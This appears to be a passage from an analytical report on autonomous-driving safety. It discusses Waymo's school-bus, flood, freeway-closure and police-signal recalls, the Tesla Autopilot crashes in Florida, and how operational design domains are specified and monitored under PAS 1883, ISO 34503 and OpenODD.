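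That estimate is per car, and a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car. In the letter to Markey, Waymo reported more than 4 million driverless miles a week for its roughly 3,000 cars. That is about 1,300 miles per car, compared with roughly 230 for a private car in the United States. If encounters with school buses rise in proportion to mileage, the gap shrinks from twelve times to about twice. The gap could be larger than that, because robotaxis also drive late at night, when there are no school buses. The right measure would be violations per stopped bus encountered, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered one.

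The district and Koopman also argue that people learn from a fine. About 98 per cent of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if only about one driver in a hundred gets a violation in the first place, hardly anyone would get two even if fines had no effect. The annual totals are more persuasive. Hafezizadeh said the district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year, and that the number fell to a little over 7,000 after it installed the cameras in 2024.

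Koopman's more important objection, which does not depend on any of these numbers, is that a robotaxi has to match a careful and competent human driver in each situation it meets, not only on average. A reader who commented on his second article disagreed, asking whether it might be worth accepting cars that are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations. The reader would have a strong case if the choice were between robotaxis with this fault and no robotaxis, but Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses without taking them off the road.

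The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Complying would have been expensive, since the request covered more than eight hours a day and both rush hours. Koopman suggested narrower measures, all of which amount to taking loading school buses out of the operational design domain until the software can handle them. Waymo could have avoided known stops at their scheduled times, used the bus-tracking app that the district has apparently had since 2016, or had its cars treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its lights show. The last rule would sometimes leave a car waiting behind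 an empty bus, but it would have kept the car on East Oltorf Street stopped.

### The NTSB investigation and NHTSA's recall query

The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, with Waymo and the school district as parties, and intends to issue safety recommendations, which are not binding. It has since added another Austin violation, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

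NHTSA can press for another recall, and it partly prompted the existing one. In an email of 24 November 2025, the head of its defects office asked Waymo whether it planned to file a recall for its fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to do so eight days later. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, which reviews whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and was still under way on 23 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

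NHTSA's reason was that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) pointed out that the total is confidential. In Austin, 19 of the 24 violations by mid-January came before that date, so NHTSA must have counted many incidents from later months or from other places, where fewer buses may carry cameras. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period since the update is up to a year long, so a majority after the update doesn't mean that the cars got worse. But that many incidents would be unlikely if the update had completely fixed the problem.

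Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March (also reported in St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Some violations may have gone uncited, because a citation requires a camera or a witness. In Austin, though, every school bus has cameras, and about 20 weeks of school fell between the end of March and early November. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have recorded around 30 violations. If the true number is zero, something Waymo changed has probably worked, but it can't have been only the update described in the recall, because Waymo's cars were still passing school buses four months after receiving it.

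## Defining where a system may operate, from Tesla Autopilot to ISO 34503

Most of the measures Koopman suggested for Waymo's school bus problem would have limited where or when the cars drove. Such limits protect people only if the car keeps to them. In two fatal crashes in Florida, the manufacturer had stated the right limit in the owner's manual, but the cars did not enforce it.

### Two trucks crossing the road

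On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on US Highway 27A near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer and went under it. The impact tore off the car's roof, and the Tesla's driver died. Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph in Delray Beach went under a trailer that was crossing US Highway 441 from a farm driveway, and the Tesla's driver also died.

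Both had switched on Tesla's Autopilot. It combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. It is therefore not an automated driving system (ADS), but like an ADS, it has an operational design domain (ODD).

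Neither car braked or warned its driver. The Model S's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were designed to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). None of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed emergency braking to respond to crossing vehicles in cars up to model year 2016. When NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. The agency found no defect in Tesla's design.

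Tesla gave a similar account of the Model 3 in the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). Emergency braking required the camera and radar detections of an object to match, and they never did. The camera software did not consistently detect and track the truck.

The truck in Delray Beach pulled out less than 4 seconds before the collision, when the Tesla was at most about 123 m away. At 69 mph (30.8 m/s), a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 68 m, so a system that recognised crossing vehicles could have taken up to 1.8 seconds to react and still stopped in time. In Williston, the drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash.

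In the notation of the first section:

- R: the car does not hit other vehicles.
- S: the car brakes for vehicles ahead in its own lane.
- K: nothing crosses that lane, or an attentive driver deals with whatever does.

Tesla had put the first half of K in writing. Its manual described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, and for areas with no cross traffic. Autopilot still operated on Highway 441, although the assumption was plainly false there. The highway had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, and about 100 large trucks a day used the farm's entrance.

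### A limit that only the driver could apply

The NTSB called the instructions in the manual "soft constraints" and the limits that the car itself imposed "hard constraints". In 2016 the hard constraints concerned the seat belt, the car's speed and the driver's hands on the wheel. None of them restricted Autopilot to limited-access roads. With cruise control on, the driver could use Autosteer wherever the car detected lane markings.

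The Model S distinguished between kinds of road. It classed State Road 24, which the driver had used earlier on the same trip, as "non-preferred" because it had no central divider, and allowed only 5 mph above the speed limit there. It classed Highway 27A, which has an earth median, as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph. But a median with gaps doesn't stop a truck from turning across the road. If the software classed roads by whether they had a divider, it used a different test from the manual's and was more permissive on a road where K was false. This is an inference from two roads, since Tesla took its road classes from a commercial map and the NTSB did not give the full rule.

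The manual could also have been clearer. One warning restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads", and both crashes happened on roads called US Highway. Another passage mentioned entry and exit ramps, but a driver who had read only the warning could easily have thought that either road was suitable.

Checking for the driver's hands on the wheel also could not make up for the missing road limit. In Delray Beach, the driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the collision, and at that speed the car would not have warned him until his hands had been off the wheel for about 25 seconds. In Williston, the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes Autopilot was on.

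### The recommendation and the answers to it

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to limit Level 2 systems to the conditions for which they were designed. It pointed out that such systems could already determine what kind of road they were on. The NTSB classed the other five manufacturers' responses as acceptable, but Tesla had not officially responded by January 2020. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying the safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop one and would act if it found a defect.

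During another investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This argument has some merit. Drivers also decide where to use ordinary cruise control, and nobody expects a car to prevent its use on a road with junctions. The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the Tesla driver's inattention.

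But the argument relies entirely on the second half of K, the attentive driver, which is the safeguard that failed in Tempe. Tesla also had the Williston crash as a warning nearly three years before the very similar crash in Delray Beach. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could be used as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying such limits.

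NHTSA acted in December 2023 through Tesla's recall of about two million cars in the United States, because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update still let drivers use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, but added checks on those who did. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, in which a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction and killed a woman beside a parked car. The jury awarded about $243 million against the company.

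Regulators outside the United States have made road type a legal condition for a more automated kind of system. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, would have excluded both Florida highways. It allows such systems only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic that prevents vehicles from cutting across.

### How engineers write an ODD

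To enforce a limit, a company must first express it in terms that software can check. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a vocabulary for this in 2020 as PAS 1883. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), by the technical author of PAS 1883, divides the conditions that matter to a vehicle into three groups. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023), keeps the same groups. BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into guidance on applying the ISO standard.

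| Group | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things fixed in place | Road type, lanes, junctions, tunnels, school zones |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles in the air, light, data connections | Rainfall in mm per hour, smoke, night |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move, including the vehicle itself | Cyclists, traffic density, the vehicle's own speed |

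Each group is divided into attributes and sub-attributes. Road surface, for instance, includes surface conditions such as ice, snow and standing water. Khastgir also addressed the dispute between Tesla and the NTSB, writing in a note to PAS 1883 that drivers should not be able to activate a Level 1 or Level 2 feature when its ODD conditions are not met.

The terms cover much of what went wrong in the earlier cases, but not all of it. PAS 1883 has an entry for automatic access control, which would include a parking lot gate, but none for a chain across an entrance. It lists vulnerable road users as a type of traffic and pedestrian crossings as a type of structure, but has no attribute for people crossing elsewhere. Both standards allow a company to add attributes, but the company has to think of them first.

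ISO also separates the ODD from two related ideas. The target operational domain is the real conditions where someone intends to run the vehicles. The current operational domain is the conditions around a vehicle at a given moment. An operator compares the ODD with the target domain before deployment, and the vehicle or its staff compare it with the current domain during the drive.

In April 2025, the standards body ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a machine-readable format for such descriptions (ASAM, 2025). A company can write an ODD as a structured text file or a spreadsheet and convert one into the other. ASAM's earlier concept paper for the format includes sample statements such as "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain", which a program can evaluate as true or false for any set of conditions.

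It can also compare two ODDs. In one of the concept paper's examples, a city expects vehicles to cope with cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow. A car designed for at most medium traffic, without cyclists, fog or snow, would not be allowed to drive itself there. Other traffic may travel at 60 km/h, but the car's top speed of 50 km/h does not rule it out, because it only has to cope with faster vehicles, not match their speed.

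### Permitted or excluded by default

No ODD lists every condition, so each needs a rule for the conditions it leaves out. ASAM calls an ODD permissive if it allows the unlisted conditions in the vocabulary, and restrictive if it excludes them.

The choice between a permissive and a restrictive reading can decide whether a system may operate where a hazard exists. PAS 1883 includes an example checklist for an imaginary system that may use motorways and other main roads if they are divided and have at least two lanes. The checklist has no row for junctions. A permissive reading therefore allows a divided road that trucks cross through gaps in the median, as in Williston, while a restrictive reading excludes junctions of every kind.

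ASAM recommends the restrictive reading as the general setting. Its concept paper quotes an argument for this from a British project on test scenarios. Some conditions that exist on the road have no term in the vocabulary, so an ODD can't mention them. A restrictive rule clearly places them outside the ODD, whereas a permissive rule leaves their status unclear. A system is also unlikely to have been designed for a condition its designers did not foresee.

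The restrictive rule also has the practical advantage that its gaps show up early. If engineers allow light rain but forget to allow wet roads, the car won't drive in the first shower, and someone will report the problem. If they forget to exclude ice from a permissive ODD, the mistake can go unnoticed until the car drives onto ice.

But a program cannot apply the rule literally to everything outside the vocabulary. Every street has features that no standard lists, such as painted manhole covers and inflatable snowmen, and a car that treated all of them as excluded could not drive on any street. In practice, a program applies the rule only to the attributes it has and ignores other features. The car therefore drives past those features as if they were inside the ODD, even though the rule formally excludes them.

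A second gap comes from the vocabulary's hierarchy. Under ISO's rules, anyone who allows a general attribute also allows everything listed beneath it, and anyone who allows a zone allows everything inside it that they don't explicitly exclude. An engineer who allows a whole city without exclusions therefore also allows its alleys and underpasses, even in an otherwise restrictive ODD.

### An underpass that stays flooded

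Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a town and operates them only when rainfall is below 7.6 mm per hour, the upper end of "moderate" rain in PAS 1883. Suppose also that a storm starts at two o'clock and brings 30 mm of rain in an hour, so the company takes its cars off the road. When the rain stops at three, conditions are back within the limit, and the company sends the cars out again.

One of the roads dips under a railway. Rain from 5,000 m² of the surrounding streets runs down into it, which makes 150 m³ of water during the storm. A pump removes 15 m³ an hour, so 135 m³ is left at three o'clock. The floor of the underpass measures 240 m², which gives a depth of

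135 / 240 ≈ 0.56 m.

The pump needs another nine hours to clear it. Until midnight, the underpass is inside the ODD and impassable.

Using rainfall to judge the depth of water on a road mistakes a rate for a quantity. Rainfall measures how fast water is arriving, while depth depends on how much has arrived and how much has drained away. The two rise together early in a storm, and a log of ordinary wet days would show hardly any difference between them. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in 2026 because of the danger from flooded roads.

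PAS 1883 would have helped a careful author because it lists flooded roadways and standing water as road surface conditions, separately from rainfall. Under the rules described above, a permissive ODD that mentions only rainfall allows the cars into the underpass, while a restrictive ODD keeps them out unless it allows "road surface" as a whole, which includes everything from ice to floods.

The company could add an attribute for the depth of water on the road, with a limit of, say, 5 cm. That closes the gap on paper, at a price in testing. Take an ODD with three levels of rainfall (none, light and moderate), three of light, three types of road and five types of junction. It has

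3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 135

combinations. An attribute for surface water with three values (none, standing water and flooded) raises this to 405. Ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and an eleventh gives 177,147. Each new attribute multiplies the total by the number of its values.

That overstates the work somewhat. Some combinations cannot occur, and engineers can test every pair of values without testing every combination. In this example, 15 well-chosen tests cover every pair, both before and after the company adds surface water. Once it does, one of the tests would have to combine "no rain" with "flooded", the pair the company overlooked. But tests of pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a flooded underpass, at night, after the rain has stopped. They also don't show how often the car would fail in ordinary use.

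### Giving the conditions probabilities

An ODD usually lists what can happen but not how often. Wiesbrock (2026) argued in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that this makes test results hard to interpret for machine-learning systems, which will always make some mistakes.

Wiesbrock illustrated the problem with software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, but in Germany, where he puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the software would be right 90.7 per cent of the time.

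Wiesbrock's remedy is to divide the ODD into classes of situations and give each class a probability. Engineers enter how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the class probabilities, since specifying them all directly would be impractical for a system of any size. He developed the method for driverless trains, whose surroundings are easier to describe than a city street.

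The dependencies would matter in the underpass. A model that treated rainfall and surface water as independent would produce floods in the middle of a dry month and dry roads in a downpour. A better model would make surface water depend on rainfall over the past several hours, so it would include floods that remain after the sky clears.

Wiesbrock also proposed that engineers should keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. "Underpass, no rain" is much too broad by this standard, because it includes both dry and flooded underpasses. But engineers have to suspect that water matters before they can divide the class. Wiesbrock conceded that such systematic refinement is hardly possible with realistic resources, though he found in experiments that even rough probabilities were better than none.

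Representative tests can also miss rare dangers. If the invented underpass floods once a year for nine hours, it is flooded about 0.1 per cent of the time. A test set of 1,000 drives through it at random hours would have a 36 per cent chance of containing no flood. Such a set gives a fair estimate of how often the car fails overall but very little information about how it copes with water. A company would therefore also need tests chosen specifically for that danger.

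### What suppliers told researchers about context

Whether an ODD includes a condition such as standing water depends on the people who write the ODD. The supplier study by Heyn and colleagues, which found that engineers often do not document assumptions as assumptions, also examined how ODDs are developed. The researchers interviewed the seven supplier employees, four people from three carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one person from a Japanese research company and one from the Swedish Transport Administration. They grouped the answers into themes, presented them to a focus group of four interviewees and kept the themes that a majority accepted.

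The interviewees did not agree on the order of work. One described starting from a use case, exploring the context in which it would happen, and deriving the ODD from that. Another started with an ODD and adjusted the use cases to fit. Either method can overlook a flooded underpass, the first if the team doesn't explore widely enough and the second if the original ODD didn't include it.

Teams had no standard method for arguing that an ODD was complete. The developers who write the functions often had no part in defining the context, although they know best what the technology can and cannot do. Unusual scenarios were particularly hard to describe because they require many assumptions, which teams often documented poorly. Ten of the 13 interviewees wanted the ODD to state road and lane conditions explicitly, and these conditions include standing water.

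Some teams erred on the side of caution, starting with an ODD that was too strict because they did not know the real context. They then extended it in small steps as they proved each one safe. This is slow and expensive, but the team has to justify each new condition before the vehicle encounters it.

All the interviewees complained that the industry had no standard format for an ODD. The study appeared in 2022, before ISO 34503 and OpenODD, so that complaint has been at least partly addressed. But a shared format does not make anyone record why a limit exists. The underpass ODD could be valid in OpenODD without recording the belief that roads are dry once the rain stops. The focus group only weakly confirms these findings, since its members had already given the researchers their views in the interviews.

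Longer checklists are one answer to the problem of completeness. Koopman and Fratrik published a well-known list in their 2019 paper on how many operational design domains, objects and events there are. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, described the list as comprehensive and noted that it includes terrain characteristics. A team that considered terrain as well as weather would have been more likely to notice that water collects at the bottom of a slope.

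### What a vehicle can check

The limit in Tesla's manual failed because the car did not enforce it. An automated driving system has to enforce the limits of its own operational design domain (ODD), which engineers call ODD monitoring. ISO expects the vehicle to compare current conditions with its ODD and anticipate reaching the boundary early enough to react. The vehicle can then ask a person to take over, continue in a more limited mode or bring itself to a safe stop. The standard does not set requirements for the monitoring.

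Shakeri, of the German Aerospace Center, gave the idea a mathematical form. Each attribute *i* has a set of possible values *Dᵢ*, such as {motorway, regional, rural} for the type of road. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of these values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, for example that the road is a motorway, that no pedestrian is present and that the speed is below 60 km/h. The ODD is the part of the OD where all the statements are true. Monitoring means measuring the current values of the attributes and checking whether they satisfy the statements.

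The definition also shows what monitoring cannot do. Suppose that two situations on the road have the same value for every attribute. They are then the same element of OD, and any specification must either allow both or exclude both. With attributes for rainfall, light and road type, the underpass at one minute to two, before the storm, and at five past three are identical:

(no rain, daylight, distributor road)

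No limit on these attributes can let the car through at the first time and stop it at the second. Even if the company set the rainfall limit to zero, the car would still drive into the water.

An attribute for water depth separates a wet road from a flooded one, but the car then has to measure the depth. A flat sheet of water can look much like a wet road to a camera, and its surface does not show how deep it is. Shakeri gives the example of a vehicle that has "no heavy smoke" in its ODD but no smoke detector, so it cannot tell when smoke has put it outside the ODD. The car uses measured values to determine whether it is within its ODD, so a flood it fails to detect has the same effect as a missing attribute.

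ISO 34503 could make this worse by requiring companies to define attributes so that the ADS can tell whether it is still within them. The requirement is sensible, because Tesla had a limit that nobody could check. But it also gives companies a reason to leave out conditions that their sensors measure badly, and under a permissive rule, any condition left out is allowed.

Companies can partly get around the limit by using information from outside the car. In PAS 1883, Khastgir allowed for off-board sensors that send an attribute's value to the vehicle, and for a dispatcher who monitors conditions during trials. A water gauge in the underpass would work, or a staff member could close the road on the map. A company could also use an easily measured substitute, such as the time since the last heavy rain, and keep its cars out of every underpass for 12 hours after a storm. Twelve hours would be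 long enough in the invented town, but the rule would also close underpasses that had drained within minutes, and it would not help with a burst water main on a dry day.

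## Flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police signals in Waymo's 2026 recalls

The company in the invented town could not keep its cars out of the underpass because the cars had no way to measure the water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car did detect a real flood, on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo wrote that the car slowed but kept driving, although its automated driving system (ADS) had registered that the water might be impassable.

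The car recognised the flooded road but responded badly, so better sensors would not have helped. In Waymo's other 2026 recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police signals, it is harder to tell whether the car failed to recognise the situation or responded badly to it.

### Slowing down for deep water

Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests that its cars do stop for deep water on slower streets. It did not explain the difference. A likely reason is that a driver behind may run into a car that stops in a fast lane, so the designers had to decide how much doubt justifies stopping. If *p* is the probability that the water is too deep, *L* the harm of driving into deep water and *C* the harm of stopping for nothing, the car should stop when

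*p L* > (1 − *p*) *C*

If *L* is fifty times *C*, the car should stop whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Waymo has published no such figures, but when its software flags water as potentially impassable, *p* is presumably well above 2 per cent.

Slowing down is a good response to shallow water, where the main danger is aquaplaning, in which a film of water lifts the tyres off the road. That danger falls with speed. In deep water a car can float, and speed has little to do with it. A car of mass *m* with a flat underside of area *A* floats once the water has risen above its underside by

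*d* = *m* / (1,000 kg/m³ × *A*)

For a car of 2,200 kg and 8 m², *d* is about 0.28 m. If its underside is 0.15 m above the road, the car floats in 0.43 m of water, and its tyres lose much of their grip in shallower water. These figures are illustrative, not Waymo's. The car would float in the hypothetical underpass at any speed.

Slowing down for water on a fast road works only if the water is shallow. Waymo has stated that its cars might slow but not stop. Its designers may have been thinking of puddles, but that is an inference.

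### Narrowing the domain as a repair

On the day of the event, Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the "approved scope of operation", its term for the operational design domain (ODD), to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded high-speed road. The remedy used weather-related controls and map changes, and did not make the cars stop for floodwater. All 3,791 affected vehicles had the new limits that day, whereas the 2024 gate update took seven weeks to reach every car.

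The recall report describes the defective equipment as the ADS "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". On that date Waymo changed where the software could drive but not the software itself, and this counted as a provisional remedy. In the notation of the first section, Waymo left the specification S alone and tried to make the domain assumption K true again.

How well this works depends on how closely the new limits match where and when roads flood. A map can mark a fast road that dips under a railway, and a weather control can close it during a storm. But reopening the road when the rain stops would repeat the mistake in the underpass example. Waymo wrote only that it had excluded conditions with an "elevated risk" of flooding. A car that meets a flood outside those conditions will still slow down and drive in, unless Waymo has since changed how its cars respond.

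It is unclear whether Waymo has released a final remedy for the flooding problem. Its recall report promised one without giving a date. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report once Waymo could describe that remedy. On 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) compared Waymo's latest freeway pause with the flood recall because in both cases the company had kept its cars away from the problem. Rivers did not mention a later software fix for floods.

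### Ramp signs and cones

Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The first publicly recorded problems with closed freeway lanes occurred in spring 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
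| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
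| 11 November | California's freeway ban takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall |

Waymo stated that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so a car could in principle have had them on its map before it set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve its cars' awareness of closures. A month later, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that separated an open lane from a closed one, so the restriction had evidently ended by then or had never applied there.

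Waymo used "and/or" in explaining the Bay Area entries, so it is unclear whether the software failed to recognise the zone, ranked other freeway hazards above it, or did both.

A lane closure is hard to recognise because the row of cones marking the barrier is mostly gaps. If the cones are half a metre wide and stand 30 m apart, more than 98 per cent of the line between the lanes is empty road. A perception system can detect and label every cone correctly and still pass on only a list of small, widely spaced objects. To treat the lane as closed, the software has to represent the row as a boundary, which no sensor can detect as an object.

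The ranking can fail even if the software recognises the zone. A closure forces traffic into fewer lanes, so cars brake and merge beside an empty one. If a lorry cuts in and the planner ranks avoiding it above staying out of the closed lane, the planner will steer through the cones. The lorry is a guess, because Waymo did not identify the "other freeway hazards". But the braking and merging that closures cause would tend to push a planner with this ranking into the closed lane. On an open freeway, moving into an empty lane to avoid a collision is good driving, so engineers would see no reason to doubt the ranking in ordinary freeway driving.

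The two causes need separate repairs. Suppose the software misses 2 per cent of closures, and at 3 per cent of those it recognises, the ranking sends the car in anyway. The car then enters

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 per cent of closures. Correcting only the ranking leaves 2 per cent, and correcting only the recognition leaves 3 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

### What the June repair depended on

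The June update, for 3,871 vehicles, addressed both causes. It helped the software recognize construction zones better and ranked them higher relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles when the software detected that the car might be in a construction zone.

All of these changes except the first depend on the car recognizing a construction zone. A car that does not detect the zone will not apply the new ranking, slow down or treat a patrol car differently. The word "might" means the software does not have to be certain, but it still has to detect some sign of construction.

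Waymo also made operational changes that did not rely on the car's sensors. It got better at identifying planned construction zones in advance, and it gave remote assistance staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. Advance information would probably have prevented the Phoenix entries, but it helps less when a crew closes a lane at short notice or a day earlier than planned. The extra remote help begins only after the car has entered the construction zone.

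### Eleven more entries and California's ban

The repair failed before the end of autumn. Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and these incidents are presumably among the eight entries that Waymo later reported for October and early November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quoted the aim of the 6 November update, which was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". That wording suggests that Waymo was keeping its cars away from closures more than improving how they behaved at one. Three days after the update, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

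Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days between 11 April and 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days between 1 October and 9 November. These similar totals don't establish that the June update failed completely, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period. The rate per mile may have fallen, since Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and probably drove more miles in the autumn. The spring total is also a minimum, because Waymo mentioned "other events" without counting them.

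At least 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days, if the Burlingame cars are among the eight. The cars share their software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same, as happened with the towed pickup in Phoenix in 2023. The 24 entries are therefore weaker evidence of how many closures the software mishandles, and there may be only a handful. One mishandled closure can also put several cars among road workers in one night.

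The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that, according to the DMV, the November incidents came after Waymo had already taken corrective action over those of 18 May. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

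Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, although the DMV has no authority outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five places where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A national pause makes sense for a fault in shared software, since the cars would have much the same problem with cones in Miami as in Burlingame.

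The second freeway recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. It includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall left out because only the fifth generation could then drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo apparently extended freeway driving to the sixth generation between the two recalls. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits the DMV, but his link leads to the recall report, so the words are probably Waymo's. If so, Waymo now attributes the fault to both recognition and response, whereas in June it wrote "and/or".

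Waymo had no final remedy by 30 November, so the interim remedy is again a narrower ODD. This limit is much easier to apply than the one for floods, because a map can reliably show which roads are freeways and the cars can avoid them without predicting anything. It can mean longer trips for passengers. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* noted that before Waymo had freeway access, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained about how long its cars took to cross the city.

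### A patrol car that closes four lanes

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that, in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on, keeping traffic behind them so that a crew can clear debris or deal with an accident on the empty road ahead. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it.

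Like a row of cones, a traffic break closes a space that is mostly empty. The patrol car occupies only one of four lanes at any moment, and the other three look clear. Drivers can recognize the closure only from how the car moves and what they understand its lights to mean. A planner that treats the patrol car as a slow vehicle with free lanes beside it will overtake. Waymo has not explained how its software interpreted the patrol cars, so this explanation is inferred from a video.

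The better response to emergency vehicles that Waymo introduced in June may not have applied in this incident, because it took effect when the software detected a possible construction zone, and press accounts don't mention one. A traffic break can happen on any stretch of freeway, though engineers who had just dealt with police cars in construction zones could reasonably have tied the fix to those zones.

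Hogan, who had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, slowed down and stayed behind the first one he encountered. He argues that driving is partly social behaviour, which people work out as they go, and that robotaxi companies will have to learn such situations "recall by recall". This is too pessimistic about design, because a rule never to overtake a moving police vehicle with flashing lights would have covered this case, and probably others, without anyone having to describe a traffic break. The rule would sometimes keep a robotaxi driving slowly behind a patrol car whose driver wanted it to pass, but that is a minor drawback.

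### An officer the car can no longer see

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns junctions where a person directs the traffic. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. According to Rivers, the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If that describes this collision, the officer had told the car to wait, and the car moved off when it lost sight of the officer.

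The car had recognised the officer and obeyed, so the design did provide for police at junctions. The gap was in what should happen to an instruction when the person who gave it disappears from view. One possible rule, with the assumption it needs, looks like this:

- R: the car does not enter a junction against an officer's instructions.
- S: the car obeys any officer it can see, and otherwise obeys the traffic lights.
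- K: if the car can see no officer, nobody is directing traffic.

K is the closed-world assumption again, and it is false when a bus passes between the car and the officer. Waymo has not published its rule, so S and K are both inferred.

Keeping the last instruction is usually more accurate over a short gap. Suppose an officer changes the instruction every 40 seconds on average, at random moments. After *t* seconds out of sight, the probability that it has changed at least once is

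1 − e^(−*t*/40)

For a three-second gap this is about 7 per cent, so a "stop" very likely still holds. After a minute it is 78 per cent, so the last instruction is of little use.

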